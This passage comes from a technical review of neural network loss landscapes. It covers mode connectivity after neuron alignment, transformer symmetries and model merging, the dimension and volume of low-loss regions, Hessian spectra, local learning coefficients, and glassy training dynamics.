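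Ainsworth and colleagues' ResNet-20 result also depended on replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's signal using averages stored during training, while layer normalisation computes the scale separately for each input. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) explained why this change matters.

Take a neuron in the first layer whose signal has variance V in both networks, and let ρ be the correlation between the two signals. At the midpoint, the blended neuron's signal is the average of the two, and its variance is

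V(1 + ρ)/2.

If matching had paired identical neurons, ρ would be 1 and no variance would be lost. Jordan and colleagues found that ρ is typically about 0.4 even after matching, which leaves a variance of 0.7V. The formula is not exact for deeper layers, but the reductions in variance compound. If every layer kept 70% of the variance, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. Jordan and colleagues measured almost no variance at the end of a blended 35-layer network, so its output hardly depended on the image.

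Their remedy rescales and shifts each blended neuron's signal so that its mean and standard deviation match the blend of the two original neurons' values. For aligned ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, this reduced the error barrier from 76 to 20 percentage points. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it left a barrier of 1.5 points.

This explains much of the barrier in deep networks, but it does not show that the straight line has no barrier, because rescaling changes the blended network's weights and so moves it off the line. Recomputing the stored averages of batch normalisation is a milder correction, since gradient descent does not set those averages. Ainsworth and colleagues recomputed them in their ImageNet experiment.

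A correlation of 0.4 also means that the matched neurons are related but not the same. If the networks were literally reordered copies of each other, perfect matching would give a correlation of 1.

### Accuracy along an aligned line

Test accuracy varies even along lines with little or no barrier. *BUMP* examined 50 aligned pairs of ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths, trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose slightly a short way in from each end and then fell towards the midpoint. At 16 times the standard width, a blend of 90% of one network and 10% of the other was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the nearer network. The gain was 0.12 points at 8 times the standard width, 0.05 at 4 times, and negligible at twice the standard width and at the standard width itself.

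The gain depended on the direction of the step. Moving the same distance in a random direction produced no gain, and moving towards a network with unmatched neurons lowered accuracy by 0.07 points. The gain was much larger in damaged networks. After the researchers deleted 95% of the weights, accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and moving towards a matched network then raised it by about 1.5 points. Matching therefore finds a direction related to the task, even though the two networks are not copies of each other.

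### Why transformers need more than reordering

Reordering neurons does not always remove a barrier, even in the toy network. The solutions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) have a barrier of 1 between them. Swapping the neurons of the second gives (0, 0, −1, −1), which reduces the barrier only to 0.25. But the network has another symmetry: its output is the dot product of the vectors (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), so rotating both by the same angle leaves the output unchanged. Rotating them by 180 degrees turns (−1, −1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0, 0), which removes the barrier.

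Zhao and colleagues proved that in linear networks with invertible weight matrices and at least two neurons per hidden layer, reordering neurons can always bring two zero-loss solutions into the same connected piece of the solution set. The signs of certain determinants separate the pieces, and swapping two neurons flips a sign. The path between the two solutions may still be curved.

ReLU networks lack the rotation symmetry, because rotating the signals changes which of them are negative. Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, have it in several places. A transformer represents each word fragment or image patch as a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The following changes leave its function intact:

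- **Rotating the residual stream.** The only nonlinear step applied directly to this vector is a normalisation that divides it by its length. Rotation does not affect length, so one can rotate everything that the layers write to the stream and undo the rotation wherever they read from it. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, but neighbouring weight matrices can absorb that step.
- **Changing coordinates inside an attention head.** A head decides which positions to draw information from by using two matrices, W_Q (queries) and W_K (keys), and only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ matters. Replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K M⁻ᵀ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix M. The same freedom exists for the two matrices that determine what information the head passes on. Some ways of encoding word positions restrict the choice of M.
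- **Reordering the heads.** A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is irrelevant.
- **Reordering neurons.** The feed-forward layers between the attention layers have ordinary hidden neurons.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) extended weight matching to these symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They found the best rotation of the residual stream with a closed formula and paired heads by comparing the matrix products, which do not depend on M. They then refined the result with a method they call learned matching. Each step blends A with the transformed B, using 40% to 60% of each, computes the loss of the blend, and adjusts the transformation by gradient descent. The original weights of A and B stay fixed.

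They trained small vision transformers, which classify images, and a reduced version of GPT-2. These are the barriers on test data:

| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
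| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With reordering alone, a barrier remained even when the order was learned. Learned matching hardly changed which heads and neurons were paired. It mainly adjusted the rotation from weight matching, mostly by less than 45 degrees.

### Pretrained models with up to seven billion parameters

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to publicly available models. They transformed both networks instead of one, kept the pairing of heads and neurons from weight matching, and trained the rotations and the changes inside the heads on blends from the whole line. The language models were mostly from the Pythia family. Each Pythia pair consisted of one model trained on a large text collection and another trained on the same collection without duplicates.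 These are some of the barriers:

| Alignment | ViT-L, ImageNet | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching by Theus and colleagues | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Li and Shen's version, one network transformed | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Li and Shen's version, both networks transformed | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Weight matching alone barely helped. When both networks were transformed, the vision transformer ViT-L kept at least 69.4% accuracy along the line between them, compared with 85.8% and 83.0% at the ends. Without alignment, accuracy near the middle was about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes.

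Li and Shen describe the barrier for Pythia-160M, which was 0.18, as near zero. The two original models had perplexities of 71 and 65, and the worst blend of them had a perplexity of 82. The barrier was also 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B, so it did not grow with size within this family. It was much higher for two versions of OLMo-7B, at 1.53, with perplexity rising from about 11 for the original models to 52 for the worst blend. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation matter as well as size.

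Transforming both networks does not add new lines to the search, because a single combined transformation of B can achieve the same result. Undoing A's rotation in both networks restores A and leaves the function of every blend between them unchanged. Li and Shen prove this equivalence and attribute the lower barriers to easier optimisation. The drop in Pythia-160M's barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 therefore came entirely from a better search, and some of the remaining barriers may also be failures of the search.

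### Narrow networks and unusual solutions

The failures in narrow networks are similarly ambiguous, because weight matching may have failed to find a suitable order, or the solutions may differ in ways that no reordering can undo. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, because nobody can check all the orders. It is even harder to disprove because it doesn't specify a minimum width, so a failure at any given width can mean that the network was too narrow. The conjecture has little direct support for convolutional networks of ordinary width.

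The barrier may not fall steadily with width. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network. After the neurons were reordered, the barrier fell, rose and fell again as width increased, a pattern called double descent.

Reordering neurons cannot bring every pair of solutions into the same basin. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks that pick out the points in one quarter of a square. One network checks the vertical coordinate in its first layer and the horizontal coordinate in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, but a loss barrier remains between them under all four possible arrangements of their neurons. Reordering fails here because it works within a layer and cannot move a feature from one layer to another.

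SGD may rarely produce such pairs, and the conjecture covers only solutions that SGD is likely to reach. But whether networks share a basin depends on how they were trained as well as on their architecture. On MNIST, weight matching failed for fully connected networks trained by SGD with too low a learning rate or by Adam with too high a learning rate. It also failed for networks early in training.

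### Aligning more than two networks

Most experiments align one pair of networks at a time, which is not enough to establish a single basin. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish two versions of the claim. In the weak version, every pair of networks has some reordering of neurons that removes the barrier between them, but the reordering may differ from pair to pair, so ten networks could have up to 45. In the strong version, each of the ten networks has a single reordering, and together these remove the barriers between all pairs.

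Only the strong version puts all the solutions in one basin. Averaging three or more networks also requires the strong version, because each network can have only one neuron order in a given average. Sharma and colleagues argue that the earlier evidence supported only the weak version.

There is some evidence for the strong version of this view, that each network can be relabelled once so that they all share a basin. Sharma and colleagues aligned two networks to a third and found that this also lowered the barrier between those two, which had not been aligned to each other directly. The effect was stronger in wider networks. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned and averaged five MNIST networks, each of which had fitted the training set perfectly. The average classified 99.5% of the training images correctly, and its test loss was 0.073, compared with at least 0.11 for each of the five. However,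 when Entezari and colleagues searched for reorderings of five networks at once, they could not lower the barriers much, even on datasets where searching with two networks had worked. This is weak evidence against the strong version, because the search had far more orders to explore.

Sharma and colleagues also found that a single reordering of neurons can align two whole training runs. The order that matched the final networks removed most of the barrier between the partly trained networks at each earlier stage. Two runs thus seem to differ in the order of their neurons from early on, and to develop in parallel after that.

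### Alignments trained on the loss of the line

Theus and colleagues, like Li and Shen, obtained their lowest barriers by training the alignment on the same loss they then reported, though they measured it on separate test data. This is legitimate in one respect, because the conjecture is that a suitable transformation exists, however one finds it. The transformations also leave the function of both original networks unchanged, so training the alignment cannot lower the loss at either end of the line between them.

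The alignment can, however, improve the middle of the path. For Pythia-160M, the rotation of the residual stream and the changes inside the heads have up to 1.5 million adjustable parameters. The low intrinsic dimensions for RoBERTa-base indicate that far fewer are enough to adapt a language model of similar size to a new task, so the alignment could adapt the blended networks to the text used to train it.

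Li and Shen's measurements suggest that this happened. They trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on other articles from the same collection. The two versions of Pythia-6.9B have perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0. A tenth of the way from either model to the other, perplexity drops to about 9.8, and in the middle it rises to 15.7. The blends near the ends are much better on WikiText than either original model, probably because training had partly fitted the alignment to WikiText. The barrier is 0.18 when measured from the ends, but 0.48 when measured from the two points a tenth of the way in.

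The aligned blend also does worse on other tasks. For Pythia-1B, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 83.9% for the original model to 64.4% for the aligned blend. On questions about everyday physics, where guessing scores 50%, it fell from 71.0% to 56.4%, only two points above the blend without alignment. Networks along a line can therefore have low loss on one kind of text and still lose much of what both original models could do.

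Weight matching avoids this problem because it doesn't use the data, so its success in wide ResNets is better evidence for a shared basin. Theus and colleagues cite an analysis by Ito and colleagues, which found that if weight matching connects network A to both B and C, it is more likely than alignments trained on the loss to connect B to C. Those alignments may fit the landscape around one particular line between two networks.

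### Straight lines to a common centre

In 2024, Sonthalia and colleagues proposed the star-domain conjecture, which is weaker than the single-basin view and better fits the evidence from networks of ordinary width. It allows barriers between solutions as long as a straight low-loss line connects one central solution to each of the others.

In the two-neuron network, for example, straight lines of zero loss connect the solution (1, 1, 0, 0) to both (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 2), because the second neuron contributes nothing to the output along either line. But the midpoint between (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 2) is (1, 1, 1, 1), where the output is 2 and the loss is 1. Swapping the neurons in one of these two solutions lowers the barrier between them to 0.25 but does not remove it.

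Lin, Li and Wu (2024) proved that typical solutions have such a centre in linear networks and in two-layer ReLU networks that learn from a teacher network. They also found supporting evidence in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sonthalia and colleagues proposed their conjecture because tests of the single-basin conjecture had needed very wide networks.

In a star-shaped set, two straight segments that meet at the centre connect any two solutions. Garipov and colleagues had already found paths of this shape, but they trained a new bend for each pair, whereas the centre of a star must work as the bend for every pair. Training can fit a centre to whichever solutions it is given, so the centre should also be tested on solutions that were not used to find it. Sonthalia and colleagues did this and found low loss on the straight lines from the centre to independently trained networks.

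## How many dimensions and how much volume low-loss regions have

At any threshold above the minimum loss, a low-loss region has as many dimensions as the network has weights, because the loss is continuous and a short enough step in any direction from a solution stays below the threshold. Lower counts come from considering only the points of exactly zero loss, or only the directions in which the region is long. The second count depends on the cutoff chosen for length. Published figures for the dimension of low-loss regions range from ten to hundreds of thousands, largely because the methods count different things.

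### Counting constraints

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, studied the set of weights with exactly zero loss. For a network with D weights, one output and squared error, trained on n examples, the loss is zero when f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ for every example. This gives n equations in D unknowns. The first equation usually leaves a smooth surface of D − 1 dimensions, and each further equation usually removes one more dimension. With more weights than examples, the zero-loss set should therefore have D − n dimensions.

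The count can fail if the surfaces touch without crossing, or if one of them has a sharp point. Cooper used Sard's theorem to show that the lists of correct answers for which this happens have zero volume among all possible lists, so an arbitrarily small change to the answers can restore the count. Where the surfaces cross cleanly, the Hessian at a solution has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zero eigenvalues.

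The two-neuron toy network, with four weights and one training example, matches both counts. Its zero-loss surface has three dimensions, and its Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and three zeros. If the correct answer were 0 instead of 1, the solutions would satisfy a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0, which describes a cone with a sharp point at the origin. For any other answer, however close to 0, the surface is smooth.

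With a second example, whose input is 2 and answer is 2, the formula predicts 4 − 2 = 2 dimensions. But the new equation only repeats the old one, so the surface still has three. If the second answer is 2.01 instead, there is no solution. This is consistent with Cooper's theorem, which gives the dimension of the solution set only if a solution exists. Cooper proved that solutions exist if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons and the activation function is a smoothed relative of ReLU. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), conjectures that they exist at much smaller widths, and notes that real networks usually lie in this less well understood range.

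With several outputs, each example contributes one equation per output. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, which give 500,000 equations, so fitting them exactly would leave a network with a million weights, such as DenseNet-40-12, about half its dimensions. MNIST has 60,000 training images and ten classes, which give 600,000 equations, three times the number of weights in the fully connected network for which Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 750. The intrinsic dimension is so much smaller than the number of equations because an exact fit fixes every output at a particular number, whereas a classifier only has to give the right class the highest output. That requirement is an inequality, which usually removes no dimensions.

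Constraint counting also treats the correct answers as unrelated to one another. Araya and colleagues analysed the opposite case, in which a small "teacher" network supplies the answers. The teacher has one hidden layer of R ReLU neurons, and a wider network with M neurons learns from infinitely many of its examples. They proved that, for p ≥ 5 inputs, the zero-loss set has an intrinsic dimension between R(p − 2) + M and R(p + 1) + M.

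For a teacher with 5 neurons, a student with 100 neurons and ten inputs, these bounds are 140 and 155, while the student has 1,200 parameters. The upper bound comes from a family of solutions in which five of the student's neurons copy the teacher's and the other 95 have output weights of zero. Each of those 95 neurons has ten incoming weights and a bias, all of which can take any value, so 1,045 dimensions are free and the remaining 155 are fixed. Constraint counting would wrongly predict that no solutions exist beyond 1,200 examples. That prediction would be correct if the answers contained a little random noise, because no setting of the weights would then fit them all exactly.

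### Curvature at a solution

For real networks, researchers can measure the Hessian at the end of training and count the eigenvalues near zero. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed it exactly for networks with about 5,000 weights. Most eigenvalues formed a bulk near zero, and a few, called outliers, were much larger.

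To explain the bulk, they split the Hessian of a network with one output into two sums:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ″ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇²fᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i, ∇²fᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of that output, and ℓᵢ′ and ℓᵢ″ are the first and second derivatives of the penalty with respect to the output. Each term of the first sum curves the loss only in the direction gᵢ, so with n examples the first sum has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. When the network fits every example exactly, each ℓᵢ′ is zero and the second sum vanishes, so the same limit applies to the whole matrix, which agrees with Cooper's count.

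If training stops slightly short of a solution, the second sum is not zero. In the two-neuron network, the eigenvalues at (1, 1, 0, 0) are 4, 0, 0 and 0. At (0.995, 0.995, 0, 0), where the output is 0.99, they are about 3.94, 0.02, 0.02 and −0.02. Sagun and colleagues likewise found small negative eigenvalues in networks they kept training long after the loss had visibly stopped falling.

There were far fewer outliers than training examples. When the data consisted of 2 to 50 clusters, each forming one class, the number of outliers in ReLU networks roughly matched the number of classes, but tanh networks showed no clear count. On 1,000 MNIST digits, widening the hidden layers from 10 to 70 neurons hardly changed the largest eigenvalues, and the additional weights only enlarged the bulk. Similarly, additional weights left the intrinsic dimension nearly unchanged in Li and colleagues' experiments.

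Large networks have too many Hessian eigenvalues to compute individually. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) instead estimated a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by the Hessian. This let them study networks with more than ten million weights, including some trained on ImageNet. After the first steps of training, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

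Two of the earlier findings only partly held for these networks. The outliers were large only in networks without batch normalisation. On ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues had almost the same total size as the positive ones (0.434 and 0.449). Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that negative eigenvalues look negligible on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because networks can fit those small datasets almost perfectly. The split into two sums supports this explanation, since the second sum stays large when many examples are poorly fitted.

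The loss can still curve slightly along a direction whose eigenvalue is near zero, and many small curvatures can add up to a large total. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, eigenvalues in a small interval around zero accounted for almost half of the sum of all the eigenvalues' absolute values. That network has about 460,000 weights, and 460,000 eigenvalues of 0.0001 would add up to as much as 46 eigenvalues of 1.

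Small curvatures also matter over long distances. If the curvature stays constant, moving 50 units in a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 raises the loss by 1.25. Two of the VGG-16 solutions that Garipov and colleagues joined are 50 units apart. An eigenvalue of 0.001 is hard to tell from zero in Ghorbani and colleagues' histograms, because smoothing spreads each eigenvalue over a width of about 0.003.

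The Hessian can also suggest a different size than direct measurements of width do. Fort and Jastrzebski found wider tunnels in networks trained at higher learning rates. But when Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a run, the large eigenvalues shrank, so the loss surface around the network became flatter. The two results are compatible because the first compares separate runs and the second compares two stages of a single run. The eigenvalues may have shrunk because, under cross-entropy, ℓ″ falls as the network becomes more confident of the right answers, which reduces the first sum in every direction.

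### What a random slice measures

When Larsen and colleagues found that the success of training in a random slice jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold dimension, they traced the jump to how large the low-loss region appears from the starting point. Their argument has four steps:

1. Surround the starting point with a sphere of radius 1. Mark each point on the sphere that lies in the direction of some low-loss point, near or far. A slice through the starting point can reach the low-loss region only if it passes through the marked patch.
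2. Measure the patch by its Gaussian width w. To find w, draw a random vector g with independent standard normal entries, take half the largest value of g · (x − y) over all pairs of points x and y in the patch, and average over many draws of g.
3. Treat w² as a dimension. If the patch is the whole unit sphere of a k-dimensional flat space, w² is about k.
4. Apply a theorem that Gordon proved in 1988. A random slice of d dimensions almost certainly misses the patch if d + w² is clearly below the total number of weights, D.

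The threshold is therefore about D − w². Larsen and colleagues call w² the local angular dimension. It grows when the target loss is raised, because more points then count as low-loss, and when the starting point moves closer to the low-loss region, because the same region then fills more of the sphere. The theorem guarantees only misses below the threshold. Above it, a hit is certain only for patches that are convex on the sphere.

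For a bowl-shaped loss, the contribution of each direction can be estimated separately. If the direction has eigenvalue λ and the target loss is ε, the low-loss region extends a distance r = √(2ε/λ) along it. Seen from a starting point at distance R from the minimum, that direction adds at least about

r²/(R² + r²)

to the local angular dimension. An exactly flat direction always counts as 1. A direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 can count as almost anything between 0 and 1:

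| Target loss | Distance from the minimum | Contribution of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.95 |

These are lower limits, and they become less accurate as the starting point approaches the minimum. Even so, they show why an intrinsic dimension such as 750 depends on the target and the kind of starting point, and is not a fixed property of the landscape. If the nearly flat directions are slightly curved, a stricter target turns more of them into constraints.

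Larsen and colleagues saw both effects in networks with between 20,500 and 272,500 weights. They first trained the network for 4, 8 or 16 ordinary steps to bring the start closer to the low-loss region. The true threshold may be lower than the measured one, because a slice may contain a low-loss point that the optimiser does not find.

They also built slices from the main directions of movement in a complete training run. In these slices, 20 to 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy, depending on the dataset and network. This is weak evidence about the size of the low-loss region, since a slice that follows a successful run already points toward a solution. Araya and colleagues suggest replacing the single threshold with a curve of the lowest loss available, on average, in random slices of each dimension. The curve would show whether the loss drops sharply around a certain dimension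 or falls a little with each added one.

### Surfaces built inside the region

A surface made of low-loss networks gives a lower limit on how many dimensions the low-loss region has, without any theory about slices. Benton and colleagues built such a surface through VGG-16 solutions, and it reached ten dimensions before its volume collapsed.

Volumes in ten and eleven dimensions have different units, so their ratio means little by itself. The collapse is easier to interpret as a height. Adding a corner to a simplex is like placing a tip over the base of a pyramid, and the new volume is the base volume times the height of the tip, divided by the new dimension. If that one step cut the volume from near its maximum of 10⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the eleventh corner lay only about 10⁻⁸ from the flat space containing the others. The search had found no useful new direction, even though it was rewarded for volume.

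Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, trained the whole surface at once instead of joining finished solutions. To train a line, they start with two random weight vectors, ω₁ and ω₂. At each step they pick a random point (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂ on the line, compute the gradient of the loss there, and use it to move both ends, the first in proportion to 1 − α and the second in proportion to α. A penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors keeps them nearly perpendicular, as the weights of separately trained networks are to each other. The method also works for curves and for simplexes with more corners.

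Networks along most of each line were at least as accurate as a normally trained network, although a ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 200 epochs to reach that accuracy and was slightly less accurate after 100. The ends of the ResNet-50 line were about 127 apart, almost three quarters of the distance between two separately trained solutions, which was about 173. Without the penalty, the ends were only 40 apart on ImageNet and 13 apart on CIFAR-10.

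Distance alone cannot explain the barriers between separate runs if training can also produce straight lines of accurate networks that are about as long as the distance between those runs. Wortsman and colleagues went up to simplexes with six corners, which have five dimensions. Each simplex is flat, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points, whereas Benton and colleagues' surfaces bend where simplexes meet.

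Neither ten nor five is an estimate of the full dimension. A flat piece of k dimensions needs k + 1 corners, and each corner is a complete set of weights. Confirming this way that a wedge of the MNIST network has 198,460 long directions would require storing 198,461 networks and training them all together.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, measures size by how quickly volume disappears as the loss threshold falls. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the surroundings of a single solution. Take a small ball around a local minimum θ*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds L(θ*) by less than ε. For small ε,

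V(ε) ≈ C ε^q (−log ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant. The exponent q is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that usually matters much less. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^q, so it takes q more bits of information to specify a point in the smaller region. (Lau and colleagues define the coefficient with the average loss over all possible data, but the geometry is the same for any loss function.)

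If all D eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid that extends √(2ε/λᵢ) along the i-th eigenvector. Its volume is proportional to the product of these D lengths, and therefore to ε^(D/2), so the learning coefficient is D/2.

Suppose the loss is exactly constant in k of the directions. The region reaches the edge of the ball in those directions whatever the value of ε, so they contribute no power of ε. The volume is therefore proportional to ε^((D−k)/2), and the learning coefficient is (D − k)/2, half the number of constrained directions. When Cooper's count applies, the coefficient for the training loss is half the number of equations. It is ½ at every solution of the two-neuron network.

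For a network with 199,210 weights, halving ε divides the volume by about 10²⁹⁹⁸⁴ if every direction is curved, but by only about 10¹¹³ if 750 directions are curved and the rest are exactly flat.

The coefficient also covers cases where counting zero eigenvalues gives the wrong answer. These are four losses in two dimensions, each with its minimum at the origin:

| Loss | Zero eigenvalues | Volume proportional to | Learning coefficient |
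|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0 | ε | 1 |
| w₁² | 1 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

The second and third losses have the same Hessian, but the third has a higher coefficient because it is not flat along w₂. The one-neuron toy network shows where the logarithm comes from. If its correct answer were 0, the loss would be a²b², and the low-loss region would be a cross whose arms get narrower farther from the origin. Its area is roughly proportional to √ε · (−log ε), so q is ½ and m is 2.

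Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave the coefficient unchanged, so it avoids the rescaling problem that affects sharpness. For the one-neuron network, the coefficient is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the sharp eigenvalues at those two points differ by a factor of about 50.

The coefficient still does not measure volume. The low-loss strip is about seven times thinner at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but only the constant C reflects this difference. The exponent matters more than C when ε is small enough, but the losses reached in training may not be that small. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 also adds a full half to the coefficient, although at practical thresholds the low-loss region may extend nearly as far along it as along a flat direction.

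The coefficient also depends on the size of the ball. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the coefficients at the points within it. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a small ball around (0, 1) has a coefficient of ½, but a ball of radius greater than 1 also includes points where w₂ is zero, so its coefficient is ¼.

In a real network, V(ε) is far too small to measure by picking random points in the ball. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander near the solution and record how much the loss rises. They sample weight vectors with probability proportional to

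exp(−(n/ln n) L(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²),

where n is the number of training examples and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards the solution. The estimate is the average loss of the samples minus L(θ*), multiplied by n/ln n. To draw the samples, each step moves the weights down a minibatch estimate of the gradient, pulls them towards θ*, and adds random noise. A step costs about as much as a step of SGD.

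A single direction with eigenvalue λ shows what this procedure counts. Write B for n/ln n. The samples spread along the direction with variance 1/(Bλ + γ), which raises the average loss by ½λ/(Bλ + γ), so the direction adds

½ · Bλ/(Bλ + γ)

to the estimate. If Bλ is much larger than γ, this is close to ½, as the theory requires. If it is much smaller, the direction hardly counts. With 50,000 examples, B is about 4,600, and if γ is 100, an eigenvalue of 0.02 contributes about half as much as a very large one. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 contributes only 0.0023, but 460,000 of them together contribute over 1,000. The choice of γ thus decides which nearly flat directions count as free, just as the distance to the minimum does for random slices.

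The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known from theory. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found lower coefficients after training with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next). The effects of learning rate and batch size agree with Fort and Jastrzebski's measurements of tunnel width. Because the two methods are completely different, this agreement makes it more likely that these two settings lead training to larger regions. But a low coefficient does not show that a region connects with any other solution. As Yao and colleagues note, singular learning theory makes extended low-loss sets unsurprising but gives no way to find a path between two given networks.

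### What plots can show

Most pictures of loss landscapes show the loss on a plane through a trained solution. Constraint counting explains why the solution is likely to look like an isolated minimum on such a plane. If 750 independent equations define the zero-loss set near the solution, a randomly oriented plane through the solution meets the set nearby only at that point, even if the set has 198,460 dimensions.

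How wide a low-loss region looks in a plot depends on the scale of the plotted directions. In the one-neuron network, adding 0.1 to b raises the loss to 0.01 at (1, 1) but to 1 at (10, 0.1). *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Hao Li et al., 2018) addresses this by scaling the plotted directions to match the size of the network's weights. In the one-neuron network, this means changing b by the same proportion at each point. Raising b by 10% gives a loss of 0.01 at both points.

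Normalisation makes two plots easier to compare, but each still shows only two directions. Hao Li and colleagues' plots suggested that residual connections, which let signals skip over layers, make the landscape much smoother. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-32 by removing the connections and measuring the entire Hessian spectrum. The eigenvalues moved closer to zero, the opposite of what they expected from the plots. The Hessian describes the immediate surroundings of one point, while the plots cover a wider area, so both results could be correct. Neither shows whether the landscape as a whole is smoother with or without residual connections.

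Deliberately chosen planes are even less representative. Benton and colleagues recount that Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019) searched for slices in which the low-loss area had a particular shape, and found shapes as odd as a cow. Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) showed that low-dimensional slices of the loss surface can contain almost any pattern. A striking shape in a plot may therefore reflect the choice of plane more than the landscape. A single connected region can produce both the separate patches of low loss in Fort and Jastrzebski's planes and the continuous valley in Benton and colleagues' planes, which pass through two solutions and a trained connecting point.

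## Whether training can move between connected solutions

A low-loss path between two solutions can exist without training following it. The algorithms that find such paths are given both endpoints, whereas SGD has no information about other solutions. Researchers have to track the weights during training to see where they go.

### Movement after the loss reaches zero

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, compared training with the behaviour of a suddenly cooled glass. A glass gets trapped in poor configurations and ages, meaning that the longer it has been cold, the more slowly it rearranges itself. To look for the same signs in neural networks, they measured how far the weights moved between step s and step s + t:

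Δ(s, t) = (1/D) Σᵢ (wᵢ(s + t) − wᵢ(s))²,

where D is the number of weights. They used four networks, ranging from one with a single hidden layer to a ResNet18, and usually kept training long after the network had classified every training image correctly.

The loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. During this fall the weights aged, meaning that the later the measurement began, the longer they took to move a given distance. The ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. After a correction for changes in the strength of the minibatch noise, Δ no longer depended on s, and for moderate t it grew in proportion to t, as it does for a freely diffusing particle.

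In the spherical spin glass that Choromanska and colleagues used as a model of the loss, the system stays near one configuration for a long time, so its displacement plateaus. Its energy settles at the level of the highest minima, because going lower would take exponentially long. The networks' displacement had no such plateau, and their loss reached its lowest possible value. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that barrier crossing does not seem to play any role in training.

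The slowdown during the descent also occurred in a network with 10,000 neurons in one hidden layer, which should have no barriers according to theory for very wide networks, so the slowdown is not evidence of barriers either. When that layer was reduced to 10 neurons, the loss stayed above zero and a plateau appeared, so glassy behaviour seems to be a property of networks that are too small to fit their data. The evidence is weaker for large networks, because the ResNet18 runs ended before the network had fully settled into diffusion and the noise correction worked less well for deeper ResNets.

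Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, used full-batch gradient descent with added random noise of a chosen temperature to avoid the complications of minibatch noise. They trained small fully connected networks to tell odd digits from even ones. In networks large enough to fit the data, halving the temperature doubled the time the weights took to move a set distance, at every temperature they tested. At zero temperature, the weights did not move. Both results are consistent with a level surface, where only noise moves the weights. In networks too small to fit the data, the time stopped depending on temperature once the noise was weak enough that the slopes of the landscape dominated the movement.

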